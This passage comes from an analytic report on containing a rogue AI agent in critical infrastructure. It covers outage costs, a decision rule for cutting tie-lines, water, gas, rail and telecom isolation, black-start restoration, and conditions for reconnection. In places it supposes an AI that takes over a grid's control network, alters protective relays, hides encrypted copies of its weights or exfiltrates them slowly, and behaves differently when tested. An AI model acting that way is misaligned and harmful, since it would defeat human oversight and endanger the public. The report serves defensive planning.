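The high figures for small businesses come from dividing moderate losses by very little electricity. Sudden interruptions do much of their damage in the first hour, so the loss per MWh falls at first as the outage gets longer, but for businesses it rises again between 8 and 16 hours. Excluding large customers connected directly to the transmission grid, which operators usually cut off less, raises the one-hour average to $61,394.

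The Texas regulator adopted the $35,685 figure in August 2024, according to Utility Dive. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, uses a lower figure. The federal regulator let MISO raise it from $3,500 to $10,000 per MWh, according to *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K* (Cook, 2025). Texas wanted its figure for planning, whereas MISO wanted higher prices during shortages to encourage companies to buy fuel and commit power in advance (MISO, 2024).

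European figures vary for other reasons. CEPA's *Estimating the value of lost load for electricity in Europe* found a higher value for households than for businesses, the reverse of the Texas result. CEPA asked how much compensation people would accept for an outage, which usually produces higher figures than asking what they would pay to avoid one. For businesses, it also used a production function, which relates economic output to electricity use. EU law prescribes a common method, but Kapeller, Kulawik and colleagues (2026) found substantial departures from it in the 13 member states they examined. ACER's *Public consultation on economic input data for European electricity system modelling* (2026) confirms that national values differ considerably, partly because of such departures.

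The €10,000 per MWh in the calculations below is therefore an assumption, though it is close to both MISO's figure and the Texas result for eight hours. None of these surveys covers a shortage that lasts for weeks.

### Replacing 900 MW or doing without it

The example company imports 900 MW, or 21,600 MWh over a full day. If local plants can replace that power at an extra €50 per MWh, isolation costs about €1.1 million a day. If customers go without that power instead, it costs €216 million a day.

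The extra €50 might be too low in a tight market. In the summer of 2024, evening prices in south-eastern Europe reached €1,000 per MWh, according to AEA's *Severe electricity price spikes in SEE in summer 2024*. If replacement power cost €1,000 more per MWh for three hours, those hours alone would add €2.7 million, which is still about 1% of the cost of leaving customers without power.

The €216 million estimate might also be too low, because it is based on every plant running at full output. Keeping 500 MW in reserve in case the largest plant fails would raise the shortfall to 1,400 MW and the daily cost to €336 million. The company would probably rely on load shedding as its reserve instead, and accept that a plant failure would cut off more customers.

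The company could also spread the shortage by rotating the outages. With a shortfall of 15%, each customer would lose power for an average of 3.6 hours a day, or 4.5 hours for the rest if the company spared a fifth of demand, such as hospitals and waterworks. ACER's *€11 billion spent EU-wide on fragmented electricity security-of-supply support in 2024* (2025) reports that EU customers lost power for less than two hours on average in all of 2024. Announcing the outages in advance would reduce the damage, since people could charge batteries and businesses could change their shifts.

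The cost of isolation therefore depends heavily on whether the spare plants exist. For a gas-fired plant in Belgium, ACER's consultation proposed a building cost of €1,328 per kW, fixed costs of €44 per kW a year and a cost of capital of 5.8%. Over 25 years, that comes to about €146 per kW a year, or €131 million a year for 900 MW. A 30-day isolation without the plants would cost about €6.5 billion. Plants built solely for isolation would therefore pay for themselves only if the company expected such an event at least once every 50 years or so.

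ACER (2024) describes the same trade-off for ordinary shortages, where a country should add capacity until another plant would cost more than the outages it prevents. The example company's plants could also earn money on normal days, which would make them easier to justify.

### A rule for deciding when to cut

A cut is worth making if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

**p × H × s > C**

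where

- p is the probability that the feared harm will happen without the cut;
- H is the size of that harm, in euros;
- s is the share of the harm that the cut would prevent;
- C is the cost of the cut.

Dividing both sides by H × s gives the lowest probability that justifies a cut, C / (H × s). Suppose an uncontrolled agent could cause €5 billion of harm and opening the tie-lines for a day would prevent half of it. If customers have to go without power, the threshold is €216 million / €2.5 billion, or about 8.6%. If local plants can replace the imports, it is about 0.04%, or one chance in 2,300. The same level of suspicion could justify opening the tie-lines on a night with spare capacity but not on a cold evening without it.

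When several cuts are possible, s has to be the additional share of harm that each one prevents. Suppose that unplugging the agent's server, which costs €100,000 a day, would prevent 40% of the harm. The threshold for doing that is only 0.005%. If also opening the tie-lines raises the prevented share to 50%, it adds just 10 percentage points, so the threshold for opening them when that leaves customers without power rises from 8.6% to 43%.

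### Where the rule is weak

Nobody knows how often an AI in a power company's control network will get out of control, so staff can't look up p, but they can still ask whether p is clearly above or below the threshold. In the earlier example, an hourly check has a detection rate of about 55% and a false-alarm rate of 1.35%, and there is one real emergency in ten years. After one alarm, the probability of a real emergency is about 0.05%, which barely passes the lower threshold and is far below the higher one. If two independent detectors both raise an alarm, the probability rises to about 1.9%, which is still too low to justify leaving customers without power. Staff would need other evidence, such as orders that continue after they have closed the agent's conduit.

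The estimate of harm is just as uncertain. If someone assumes a disaster would cost €500 billion instead of €5 billion, the expensive threshold falls from 8.6% to 0.09%, and almost any suspicion would justify a blackout. The company should therefore choose a few harm scenarios in advance, while people are calm, and require evidence for the more extreme ones.

Costs also grow with time. The table keeps the harm at €5 billion and the prevented share at one half.

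| Length of isolation | Cost with spare plants | Threshold | Cost without them | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | €1.1 million | 0.04% | €216 million | 8.6% |
| 1 week | €7.6 million | 0.3% | €1.5 billion | 60% |
| 30 days | €32 million | 1.3% | €6.5 billion | Never worthwhile |
| 90 days | €97 million | 3.9% | €19 billion | Never worthwhile |

Without spare plants, the cost exceeds the €2.5 billion of preventable harm in less than 12 days. The company could afford to cut its data links for the three months that ASD asks for, and could afford to cut its tie-lines for that long if it had enough plants of its own. Without those plants, only a much larger threat could justify cutting the tie-lines for three months.

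Staff who apply the rule afresh each morning can keep renewing the isolation without reducing the danger. At a probability of 10%, another day appears to prevent €250 million of expected harm for €216 million, so they would renew it. But if they haven't removed the agent or learned anything new, they have only postponed the danger by a day. After 12 days, the isolation would have cost more than the harm itself. It is worth the cost only if staff use the time to lower the probability, for example by rebuilding the servers the agent could reach. The order to isolate should therefore state what they have to finish and by when.

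Deaths are the hardest losses to include in a cost estimate. Texas's health department counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of customers lost power. Cold killed most of the victims, though the outages did not cause all of the deaths. A survey of what households would pay to avoid a power cut measures little of such losses, and it gives less weight to poor people, who can't offer as much money. By the Texas cost figures, the cheapest way to share out a shortage is to cut off households first, although some of them depend on electric heating or medical equipment.

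The company can avoid putting a price on lives by applying the rule to deaths separately. Suppose a complete blackout caused by the agent would kill 200 people, opening the tie-lines would prevent half of those deaths, and a day of rotating outages would kill two. Opening the tie-lines would save lives on balance only if the probability of the blackout were above 2%. In freezing weather, the outages might kill ten people instead, raising the threshold to 10%, above the 8.6% from the financial calculation. Heated public shelters and a list of customers with medical equipment would reduce these deaths, but the company would have to organise both before the emergency.

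## Isolating water, pipelines, railways and telecommunications

When an operator opens a grid's tie-lines, supply and demand have to balance within seconds. Water and gas companies have more time because towers and pressurised pipes hold a reserve, and a railway can stop its trains. Telecommunications companies have a different problem, because isolating their networks disrupts the connections they provide.

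### Water

A water utility can cut its control network off from its office, its suppliers and the internet while water keeps flowing. Pumps lift treated water into towers and reservoirs, and gravity carries it from there to the taps. If a town in the example company's area uses 250 cubic metres an hour and its tower holds 2,000, the pumps could stop for eight hours before the tower ran dry.

Braham, a small city in Minnesota, needed this reserve when an attack disabled its control computers. Elisity, a security vendor, reports that the city's treatment plant was offline for about two hours, while the city drew on its water tower and asked residents not to water their lawns. Plymouth, also in Minnesota, disconnected equipment with mobile connections at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and switched to manual operation. The incident checklist from the US environmental regulator,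 EPA (2024), includes the same step. In a separate alert, EPA says hackers linked to Iran's government have forced some water systems to operate manually for a time.

If an AI had controlled the chemical dosing, staff would also have to test the water themselves. The reserve gives them time to do this, because badly treated water usually takes hours to reach most taps. They have less time with sewage, because the pits at pumping stations are small and some can overflow within an hour or two of the pumps stopping.

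Small utilities may not have enough people. Keeping one person at a treatment plant around the clock takes four employees if they work 12-hour shifts and have as many days off as on, and someone still has to visit the towers and pumping stations. WaterISAC's *Cybersecurity Fundamentals Small System Compendium* (2024) notes that many small and rural utilities outsource their technology, so cutting outside connections would lock out the contractors who understand it. The compendium also advises staff not to discuss an incident with unknown callers, even those who claim to be from the FBI or WaterISAC, which is good protection against an AI that imitates voices.

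Losing electricity is a bigger danger to a waterworks than losing data. On 6 January 2025, a winter storm cut power to the treatment plant in Richmond, Virginia. WaterISAC's *After-Action Report from the City of Richmond's Recent Water Crisis* explains that the outage shut down SCADA and that valves couldn't close automatically. According to Axios' *2 power outages, massive early flooding and more takeaways from Richmond's third-party* (2025), at least six feet of water flooded the basement within ten minutes and damaged the main computer system. Workers couldn't close the valves without power either, so water kept coming in for more than two hours. They had no written training manual on site.

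The city told people to boil their water about 11 hours after the power failed, and Virginia Business reports that some residents had already noticed low pressure. State investigators found that staff had not maintained the backup batteries properly. Richmond and three neighbouring counties had lifted their warnings by 11 January, according to the Virginia Department of Health. No hacker was involved, but the plant failed at what a waterworks must do in isolation. A utility that plans to run by hand should check that each important valve has a handwheel and that someone on shift has turned it.

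### Gas and oil pipelines

Pipeline companies can cut their outside data links if they have enough staff to operate without them. Workers at the compressor stations, which push the gas along, can control the pressure locally, report by telephone and turn many valves by hand. If the companies also lose SCADA, leak detection is among the first functions to fail, because the software has to compare readings from along the whole pipe.

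Gas can be compressed, so a pipeline also holds a reserve, which engineers call linepack. A pipe 100 km long and one metre across has a volume of about 78,500 cubic metres. Each 1-bar drop in pressure releases roughly that volume of gas, measured at atmospheric pressure. If the pressure can safely fall from 70 to 50 bar, the pipe can deliver about 1.6 million cubic metres with no gas coming in.

A gas-fired plant that produces 500 MW at 55% efficiency burns about 91,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, at 10 kWh per cubic metre. The pipe could supply that plant for about 17 hours, or three such plants for under six. In cold weather the gas would run out sooner, because homes would be using it too.

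If the pressure in a local gas network falls too far, boilers and pilot lights go out, and engineers have to visit every building before they can safely restore the supply. To prevent this, gas companies cut off large customers first, often including power plants.

Oil and petrol hardly compress, so a liquid pipeline can store almost no extra fuel under pressure (linepack). When its pumps stop, its customers depend on the fuel in local tanks, as Colonial Pipeline's did in 2021.

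### Railways

Engineers design railway signals to fail safe. On many lines, a weak current runs through the rails and keeps a relay closed. A train's wheels short-circuit the rails, which opens the relay and turns the signal behind the train red. A power failure also opens the relay, so cutting the electricity stops trains instead of letting them collide.

Dispatchers can keep some trains moving by radio, giving each driver permission to pass a red signal slowly, while staff on the ground move the points with a crank. Far fewer trains can run this way, and electric ones still need power. *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) lists trains, trams and metros among the services that stopped immediately in the blackout.

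Fail-safe design mainly protects against broken equipment. In modern systems a computer decides which signals may turn green, and an AI that could rewrite that computer's program might get around the protection. Staff who suspected this would have to stop the trains.

A railway can also stop when its signals are working. All trains run by DSB, Denmark's largest train operator, stopped on 29 October 2022 (*Josef Doppelbauer*, ERA, the EU's rail agency, 2023). The drivers got information critical to operations from Digital Backpack 2, an app on their phones or tablets. Criminals had broken into a testing environment at Supeo, the company that supplied the app, and Euronews (2022) reports that Supeo responded by shutting down its own servers. The trains started running again at 1 p.m.

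SecurityWeek describes a security incident at an IT supplier, while Security Affairs wrote that the attackers had probably targeted operational technology (OT). DSB's account supports SecurityWeek's, because DSB's head of security called the break-in an economic crime that hadn't targeted infrastructure.

Supeo had good reason to isolate itself, but doing so stopped a national railway for several hours. The same could happen if a supplier shut down its servers to contain an AI. The trains might have kept running if each driver's device had stored a copy of the information, provided the copy was recent enough for the safety rules.

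### Telecommunications

A telephone or internet company that cut all its outside connections could no longer provide its service. CI Fortify doesn't name telecommunications, but its exception for organisations that depend on internet-facing services fits these companies well. ASD suggests that such organisations strengthen their boundaries and consider cross domain solutions, which control what information passes between a trusted network and a less trusted one. ASD also advises all operators to prepare for a quick rebuild by keeping tested offline backups of firmware and settings and storing spare equipment where crews can reach it.

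A telecommunications company can still isolate the separate network its engineers use to manage the routers. Customers' traffic would keep flowing, but nobody outside could change the routers' settings. This would help protect the company from an AI but would not contain the AI, because it could still send data through the routers as any customer can.

The company could go further and cut its links abroad while keeping domestic calls working. This would make foreign websites unreachable and might disrupt service in other countries. Morocco's mobile masts had power throughout the Iberian blackout, but some of its operators relied heavily on routes through Spain. Kehoe (2025) reports in *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* that popular websites took over 20% longer to load than a week earlier. Operators that also had cables to France or Italy had less trouble.

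### How long telephones and the internet lasted in the Iberian blackout

After excessive voltage brought down the Iberian grid on 28 April 2025, mobile masts that had batteries or generators switched to them. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* puts battery life at Portuguese masts at two to eight hours. Beck Peccoz estimates that mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four.

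Kehoe measured the loss of service using signal scans that phones make in the background. In Spain, fewer than 0.5% of users had no service before the blackout. After two hours, about 12% of users on the worst-affected network had none. The share then rose more slowly until a second wave of failures four to eight hours after the blackout began. Kehoe infers from this pattern that many masts had enough battery power for two, four or six hours. Between 21:00 and 22:00, more than half of users in many regions had no service.

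Portuguese operators differed much more from one another. The table shows the peaks and likely causes in Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*.

| Operator in Portugal | Customers without service at the peak | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| MEO | Just over 16% | Large batteries at many masts |
| NOS | Nearly 30% | More backup than Vodafone at masts the two don't share |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% | Uneven backup, which ran out in stages |
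| DIGI | Over 90% | Small batteries, and probably a failure in its central systems |

All four operators faced the same blackout, so choices they had made beforehand probably explain much of the difference between them. DIGI's network was also newer and mostly in cities, where rooftops have little room for batteries.

Home internet connections failed when routers lost power, so more people used the mobile networks. Lusa's *Portugal* (2025), a news agency's summary of the telecommunications regulator's findings, reports that fixed lines gave very limited access to the emergency number. Calls still got through where at least one mobile network was working.

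Data centres lasted longer because they have generators. The industry standard calls for 12 hours of fuel, but the grid was down for 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*. Refuelling was difficult because petrol stations had no power and, as Beck Peccoz recounts, traffic jams held up the tanker trucks. At one data centre, the generators began to fail before fuel became a concern elsewhere, and the Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* traces a second drop in internet traffic to the failure there. Traffic at four large Iberian internet exchanges, where networks pass data to one another, fell by 33% to 70%.

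Shreedhar and colleagues also simulated what happens to such exchanges when a grid splits. They mapped 275 of them in Europe to the substations that probably supply them, then removed the 5% of substations most central to the grid. The removals directly cut power to only 0.1% of exchange sites. Once the grid broke into islands, the share rose to between 9% and 52%, depending on how many islands the researchers assumed would survive. Backup power would keep these sites running for the first hours, but splitting a grid to contain an AI would probably still cut communications well beyond the place where operators open the lines.

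Spain now plans to require more backup. *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026), a press release from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, describes a rule that would give operators three years to ensure that mobile coverage lasts four hours in a blackout for 75% of the population. Regional facilities would need 12 hours of backup and the most important national ones 24. The rule was still awaiting approval in late October, according to El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras* (2026).

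Four hours of battery would not have been enough in 2025, but it could nearly cover the example company's rotating outages of 4.5 hours a day. If those hours came in a single outage, a mast would stop working for the last half hour. Splitting them into two outages of 2.25 hours would avoid this, as long as the battery could recharge in between.

The company's dispatchers should not depend on those masts to phone set-points to the plants. They need their own radios or satellite phones, with enough backup power for a long isolation.

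### Gas and electricity need each other

Gas-fired power plants need a steady supply of gas, and the gas network needs electricity. Many pipeline compressors burn gas from the pipeline, but others have electric motors, and even the gas-driven ones need a little electricity for their controls.

This caused trouble in Texas in February 2021. Cold weather had reduced gas production and shut down power plants. Some of the outages that followed cut power to gas wells, processing plants and compressors, partly because their owners had never registered them as critical customers. This left power plants with even less fuel.

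The example company could make the same mistake. Suppose an electric compressor station uses 30 MW and supplies three gas-fired plants that produce a total of 1,500 MW. Disconnecting the station would reduce the company's 900 MW shortfall by 30 MW. Less than six hours later, the pipe would have too little pressure to supply the plants, and the company would lose 1,500 MW. The station therefore belongs on the list of customers to spare, and automatic load-shedding relays should leave it connected.

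The compressor station might also be outside the company's area. If it were in the city that the company planned to leave out of its island, the island's fuel would depend on a neighbouring grid. An AI that brought down that grid could shut down the island's plants without getting into the company's network.

### Which sectors can stand alone

Cutting a sector's data links is a different matter from cutting off the power, fuel and telephone service it buys from other sectors.

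| Sector | Can it cut its outside data links as a whole? | What it still needs from other sectors | What others lose if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Usually, if it has enough staff | Electricity, chemicals, telephones | Drinking water, firefighting, some industrial cooling |
| Gas | Yes, with crews at its stations | Electricity for some compressors, telephones | Fuel for power plants and heating |
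| Railways | Yes, but most trains may stop | Electricity, radio, suppliers' data | Transport for staff and freight |
| Telecommunications | No, only its management network | Electricity, diesel | The calls that other sectors use to work by hand |

Water is the best candidate for isolating a whole sector. Most waterworks serve one town or region, so each can be disconnected separately, and none has to be disconnected within seconds. Gas companies can isolate their computers in a similar way, but closing a pipeline at the edge of a region leaves that region with only the gas already inside it. Railways are easy to isolate safely if it is acceptable for trains to stop running.

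Telecommunications is the sector that the others most need during an isolation, because staff have to relay by telephone what the severed data links used to carry. If an AI had taken over a carrier's routers, shutting them down might stop it from spreading, but it would also cut off phone contact with the crews at substations, compressor stations and waterworks. Those crews would need independent radios before anyone shut the routers down.

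It therefore makes more sense to isolate the physical networks by region than by sector. The example company could draw its island to include the compressor stations, waterworks and main telephone exchanges its area depends on, then give them power first. The data networks, however, need to be separated by sector. If the company connected all these services to one control network, an AI that got into the waterworks could also reach the power plants.

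## Restarting and reconnecting

When an island collapses, most of its power plants can't restart by themselves. A large plant needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can produce any. Any generator bigger than 30 or 40 MW needs a smaller one to start it, as an engineer explained to Sobczak (2018) in *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*.

### From one generator to a grid

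A black start restarts a dead grid from generators that need no outside power. It goes roughly like this:

1. Staff open breakers throughout the dead grid. Otherwise the first generator would have to supply every customer at once, and it would stall.
2. A black-start unit, often a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine, starts with power from its own batteries or diesel engine.
3. Operators energise a cranking path, the chain of lines and substations between this unit and a larger plant. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, as they did in Spain in 2025, so operators add one piece at a time.
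4. The larger plant uses this power to start its own equipment, then helps to start the next plant.
5. Along the way, operators reconnect customers in blocks, partly because generators need some demand to run steadily.
6. Once several islands are running, operators join them together.

One generator in each island has to hold the frequency constant while the others share the load, and not every plant can do this. FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) reports that, according to one transmission company, there was no verified list of spare plants able to hold the frequency constant. Texas has since required owners to report whether their plants can.

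Reconnected customers also draw more power than they did before the blackout. Fridges, heaters and air conditioners normally switch on at different times, but after hours without power they all start together. Their motors cause a surge in demand for a few seconds, and demand can stay high for an hour or more, until rooms and fridges return to their usual temperatures.

This limits how large a block a small island can pick up. If the plants raise their output at a steady rate from the moment the block connects, the frequency falls by about

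**f0 × B² / (4 × H × S × r)**

where B is the power the block draws, in megawatts, and r is how fast the plants can raise their output, in megawatts per second. As in the earlier formula, f0 is the normal frequency, H the inertia constant and S the combined rating of the running machines.

Suppose the example company has restarted machines that are rated at 400 MVA, have an inertia constant of 4 seconds and can add 5 MW per second. Connecting a block that draws 20 MW lowers the frequency by about 0.6 Hz, to 49.4 Hz. If the same block draws 40 MW because its equipment is cold, the frequency falls by 2.5 Hz, to 47.5 Hz, where plants disconnect and the restart fails.

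The block can draw at most about 25 MW without pulling the frequency below 49 Hz. If cold equipment doubles the block's demand, operators should choose one that normally draws no more than 12 MW. Once the island has ten times as many machines, it can pick up blocks ten times as large, so the restart speeds up as machines are added.

### Joining two islands

Before operators close a line between two islands, they check that the two sides of the open breaker closely match. The frequencies should differ by no more than about 0.1 Hz and the voltages by no more than a few per cent. The phase angle, which is how far one side's cycle is ahead of the other's, should be no more than about 10 degrees.

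If the frequencies of the island and the main grid differ by 0.1 Hz, the phase angle between them goes through 360 degrees every ten seconds, so the breaker has to close when the angle is near zero. If it closes when the two sides are 180 degrees apart, the resulting current can damage generators and trip the line again. A synchronism-check relay normally blocks the breaker from closing until the differences in voltage, frequency and phase angle are all within limits.

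An AI that had altered this relay could let the breaker close while the two sides are far out of phase. Staff can guard against this with a synchroscope, a dial whose needle shows the phase difference, if they wire it directly to the measuring transformers on both sides of the breaker.

Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that the joined grid will be stable. Cheng and Clark note that islands that are stable separately may become unstable once reconnected, so their method also tests the combined grid.

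### Texas came close to needing a black start

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, Texas power plants were freezing or running short of gas, and the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 Hz (60 Hz is normal). Generators there may disconnect after nine minutes below that level, but the frequency recovered after about four and a half. According to NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, if it had stayed that low for another four and a half minutes, the grid would have lost about 17,000 MW of generation and risked a complete blackout.

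At about 1:45 that morning, six of the state's 28 black-start units were out of service or unable to run at full output, which removed 14% of black-start capacity. Over the storm, 82% of the units had an outage, a failed start or a reduction in output at some point. These problems didn't all occur at once, but a restart could have taken days, and units that were working at 1:45 might have failed before it was finished. Texas also couldn't count on much outside help, because its only links to other grids were direct-current ties with a total capacity of 1,220 MW.

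Mechanical and electrical faults caused the largest loss of black-start capacity, followed by fuel problems. All 28 units used gas as their main fuel, and only some could switch to another. The Texas grid operator's simulations show that it has enough black-start units, but FERC points out that the simulations assume gas will keep flowing during a blackout. That assumption is optimistic because parts of the gas network need electricity. Some owners keep enough oil on site for 72 to 96 hours at full output.

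Outside Texas, too, black-start units have had outages. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) reports that more than 150 of them, totaling about 19,000 MW, had outages in the eastern United States during a storm in December 2022. An AI trying to keep a grid down would also have few targets to disable if it concentrated on black-start units.

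### Britain's restoration standard

Britain has set a binding target for restarting its grid. Under its *Electricity System Restoration Standard*, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. The arrangements must be in place by 31 December 2026.

NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft, predicts that NESO will meet the deadline. By then, 83% of the generating capacity under contract should be able to last 72 hours without outside power. NESO had completed 13 assessments of black-start plants and scheduled four more.

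The speed of restoration depends heavily on how quickly local network companies can reconnect customers. NESO calculates that connecting one block every ten minutes would cut the time needed to reach 60% by about a third, and the companies have said they are confident of achieving that interval. NESO also assumes in its model that one block in 20 fails to connect. Reducing this to one in 100 would cut the time by about a quarter.

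No rule requires that interval yet. NESO's *GC0186* (2026) proposes that network companies switch fast enough to keep up with the plants, and would give the seven regional restoration plans a formal basis. The proposal is not expected to reach the regulator, Ofgem, until late spring 2027. NESO doesn't consider the delay critical, but Britain will enter 2027 with a target that rests partly on modelling and the companies' assurances. Most tests of black-start plants also stop at energising a dead section of a substation, because fuller tests require more outages and staff.

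### Spain and Portugal, hour by hour

The recovery from the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 is the best recent example of a large restart. The times below come from ENTSO-E's investigation and are in Spanish time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid collapses |
| 12:44 | A first line from France brings power into Spain |
| 13:04 | The connection to Morocco is live again |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants have begun black starts |
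| 13:35 | A second line from France, further east, is live |
| 16:11 | Portugal's first black-start plant succeeds |
| 17:26 | Portugal's second black-start plant succeeds |
| 18:36 | A first line brings power from Spain to Portugal |
| 21:35 | A larger line between the two countries is live |
| 29 April, 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| About 4:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |

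Spain had outside power after 11 minutes. Portugal had to rely on its own black-start plants because its neighbour, Spain, had also lost power. The first plant took more than three and a half hours to start.

If the example company had separated because of an AI, it might be closer to Portugal's position, because its neighbours could have power and still refuse to reconnect until they were satisfied that the AI was gone. The Iberian operators could also trust their control systems, although the telephone networks were failing. Their restart times are therefore probably a best case for an AI emergency.

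### Restarting while the attack continues

DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent four years working on how to restart a power grid while hackers are still attacking it. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes the programme, called RADICS, and its seven exercises. Most took place on Plum Island, a government research site off Long Island, where engineers could run a small grid separately from the public one.

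In the scenario for the November 2018 exercise, a cyberattack had left the region without power for a month and the backup batteries were empty. Staff from real power companies ran two fictional ones. They had to start each with a diesel generator, build a cranking path from substation to substation, and supply an old laboratory that the organisers had declared critical, while a team of hackers tried to stop them.

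One of the companies began the restart by hand, sending workers out to flip switches because its staff assumed the computers couldn't be trusted. The researchers' tools also avoided the grid's own data, using separate sensors to measure whether power was flowing and their own communications network.

It took six days to get both companies running and supplying the laboratory. A cyberattack then knocked out one of them, and staff had to route power from the other. The laboratory had power again by the end of the seventh day, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018).

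Several things went wrong. The researchers spent a day chasing an attack that turned out to be an ordinary irregularity in the grid. Rain grounded a balloon that was supposed to detect live lines from the air. Some tools didn't present their results in a form that grid staff could use. Others needed a specialist on site, who first had to wait an hour or two for the ferry. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, expected such waits to last days in a real blackout because there would be too few specialists.

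By the last exercise, in October 2020, the grid had grown to include three companies, and power-company volunteers and the National Guard ran the tools themselves. This matters for the example company because it couldn't count on having researchers at every substation.

The exercises are better evidence of what slows a restart than of whether one would succeed. The hackers adjusted their attacks to how well the defenders were doing, so Defense One judged that success in 2018 was almost guaranteed. The grid was also small, with 17 substations and three generators according to Red Balloon Security (2022), a company that took part. An AI might attack many substations at once, without needing to save any attacks for a later exercise. T&D World notes that nobody has yet had to attempt this kind of recovery after a real attack.

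### Rebuilding from clean copies

Staff can restore power by working around infected devices, but the devices remain a danger until they are rebuilt or replaced. To do that, staff need known-clean copies of each device's software and settings, made before the AI had access and kept offline since.

It is hard to know which backups are old enough to predate the agent's access. If the example company's agent had been working on the control network for eight months, every backup from those months would be suspect. Engineers could get a relay's firmware (its built-in software) from the manufacturer, but the settings are the company's own, so engineers would have to check them against printed records or work them out again.

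Staff can check software by calculating its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the manufacturer's. This is reliable only if they calculate the hash on a clean computer, because an infected relay could report the expected code. They may therefore have to read the relay's memory with separate equipment, overwrite it completely or install a spare.

When RADICS ended, grid devices didn't support this kind of examination. One of its teams was designing a physical port through which authorised staff could inspect a device's memory. Another DARPA project built a sensor that picks up a controller's faint radio emissions and compares them with those it gives off when running its normal software. The sensor doesn't rely on the controller's own reports, and by the final exercise it was contributing alerts. Such a sensor can flag a suspicious device but can't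 prove that a device is clean.

If the company has 1,200 relays and controllers, and ten crews can each check and reload six a day, the job takes 20 days. Staff would want to restart the grid long before that, so they would have to run the unchecked substations by hand.

The order also matters, because one infected device could undo the work on all the others. The company could rebuild in this sequence:

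1. New workstations and the store of clean copies, on a network that shares no equipment with the old one.
2. Network switches, the log-in service and the clock.
3. The SCADA servers, at first with no substations connected.
4. The black-start plants and the substations on their cranking paths, then the other plants and substations one at a time. Staff compare each site's readings with hand-held meters before they allow remote commands.
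5. Data links to neighbouring companies, at first in one direction only.
6. The office network and suppliers' remote access.

### What to show before reconnecting

The company can reconnect its power lines before its data links. A tie-line brings in 900 MW without giving an AI a way across, as long as the fibre on the towers stays disconnected. The tie-line also makes the company's grid much harder to disturb.

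There appears to be no published standard for reconnecting after an AI emergency. The conditions below are one reasonable set, and each includes something outsiders can check for themselves.

| Connection | What the company should show | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-lines | For three days, no plant or breaker has moved without an order from staff, and remote commands are blocked at all five substations | Neighbours, with their own meters and a visit |
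| Outgoing data | The data pass through a diode, and the readings match the neighbours' own | Neighbours |
| Two-way data | Staff have rebuilt every device that can reach the link, and both sides can cut it by hand | An outside security team |
| AI that only advises | The company knows why the agent went out of control, and staff can schedule the plants without it | The regulator |
| AI that sends set-points | Months of sound advice, fixed limits that the AI can't change, and a tested way to cut it off | The regulator and neighbours |

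Neighbours would have to meet the same conditions, since the AI could be in their control rooms instead.

An AI should have to meet a higher standard than a rebuilt server before it returns to service. Restoring a server from a clean copy removes whatever an intruder did to it, but restoring an AI this way may bring back the fault that caused the emergency, because that fault could be in the model itself. If nobody can explain what went wrong, the company should choose a different model or do without one.

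Good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence, since a model may behave differently when tested, so the company should rely more on limits that work whatever the model does. For example, a separate device could reject any orders that would change the plants' combined output by more than 50 MW in an hour. The agent that ordered 300 MW too little would then have needed six hours to create that shortfall, giving staff time to notice. The company should also wait until the tie-lines have closed, because the same mistake would do much more damage in an island.

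### Why nobody can certify that no copy remains

Gruetzemacher's framework requires responders to neutralise the threat completely before anyone lifts the containment measures. At present, nobody could certify that the threat had been completely neutralised.

Checking that a device is clean before reconnecting it is difficult, partly for technical reasons. An encrypted copy of a model's weights looks like any other encrypted file. An AI could also leave behind a small program that fetches a new copy later, and no scanner can recognise every such program. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is a virus. Comparing a device's software with a known-clean copy avoids this problem, because staff only have to check that the two are identical. But this works only for devices they know about and have clean copies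 for.

The larger difficulty is that the company can list its own computers but can't search those of its suppliers, its neighbours or strangers abroad, where the AI could also be running. A month without any sign of the AI is weak evidence that it's gone, because it could be waiting for the company to reconnect.

Staff can still narrow down where a copy might be. A large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than a protective relay can store. Only the servers and storage systems could hold a copy, and the company could replace all of their disks. Staff would then need to check the relays and controllers only for small programs.

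Traffic records can help show whether a copy got out. Sending 500 gigabytes over a link that carries 10 megabits per second takes more than four and a half days. If the company kept records of that link where the agent couldn't reach them, and they show no such transfer, a full copy probably didn't leave that way. Over a link 100 times as fast, the transfer would take little more than an hour and be easier to miss. The agent could also have compressed the weights or sent them in small pieces over several months.

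Suppose staff put the chance of a surviving copy at 20% before the search, and their search would find one 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4%. Even if a surviving copy were certain to cause the €5 billion of harm in the earlier example, a 2.4% chance would be too low to justify another day with 900 MW of demand unserved, which requires 8.6%. If local plants could replace the imports, another day of isolation would still be worthwhile, provided staff used it to keep searching.

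A second, equally good search would reduce the chance to about 0.25% if it were fully independent of the first. Two searches for the same kinds of files are not independent, because a copy hidden well enough to escape one could easily escape the other.
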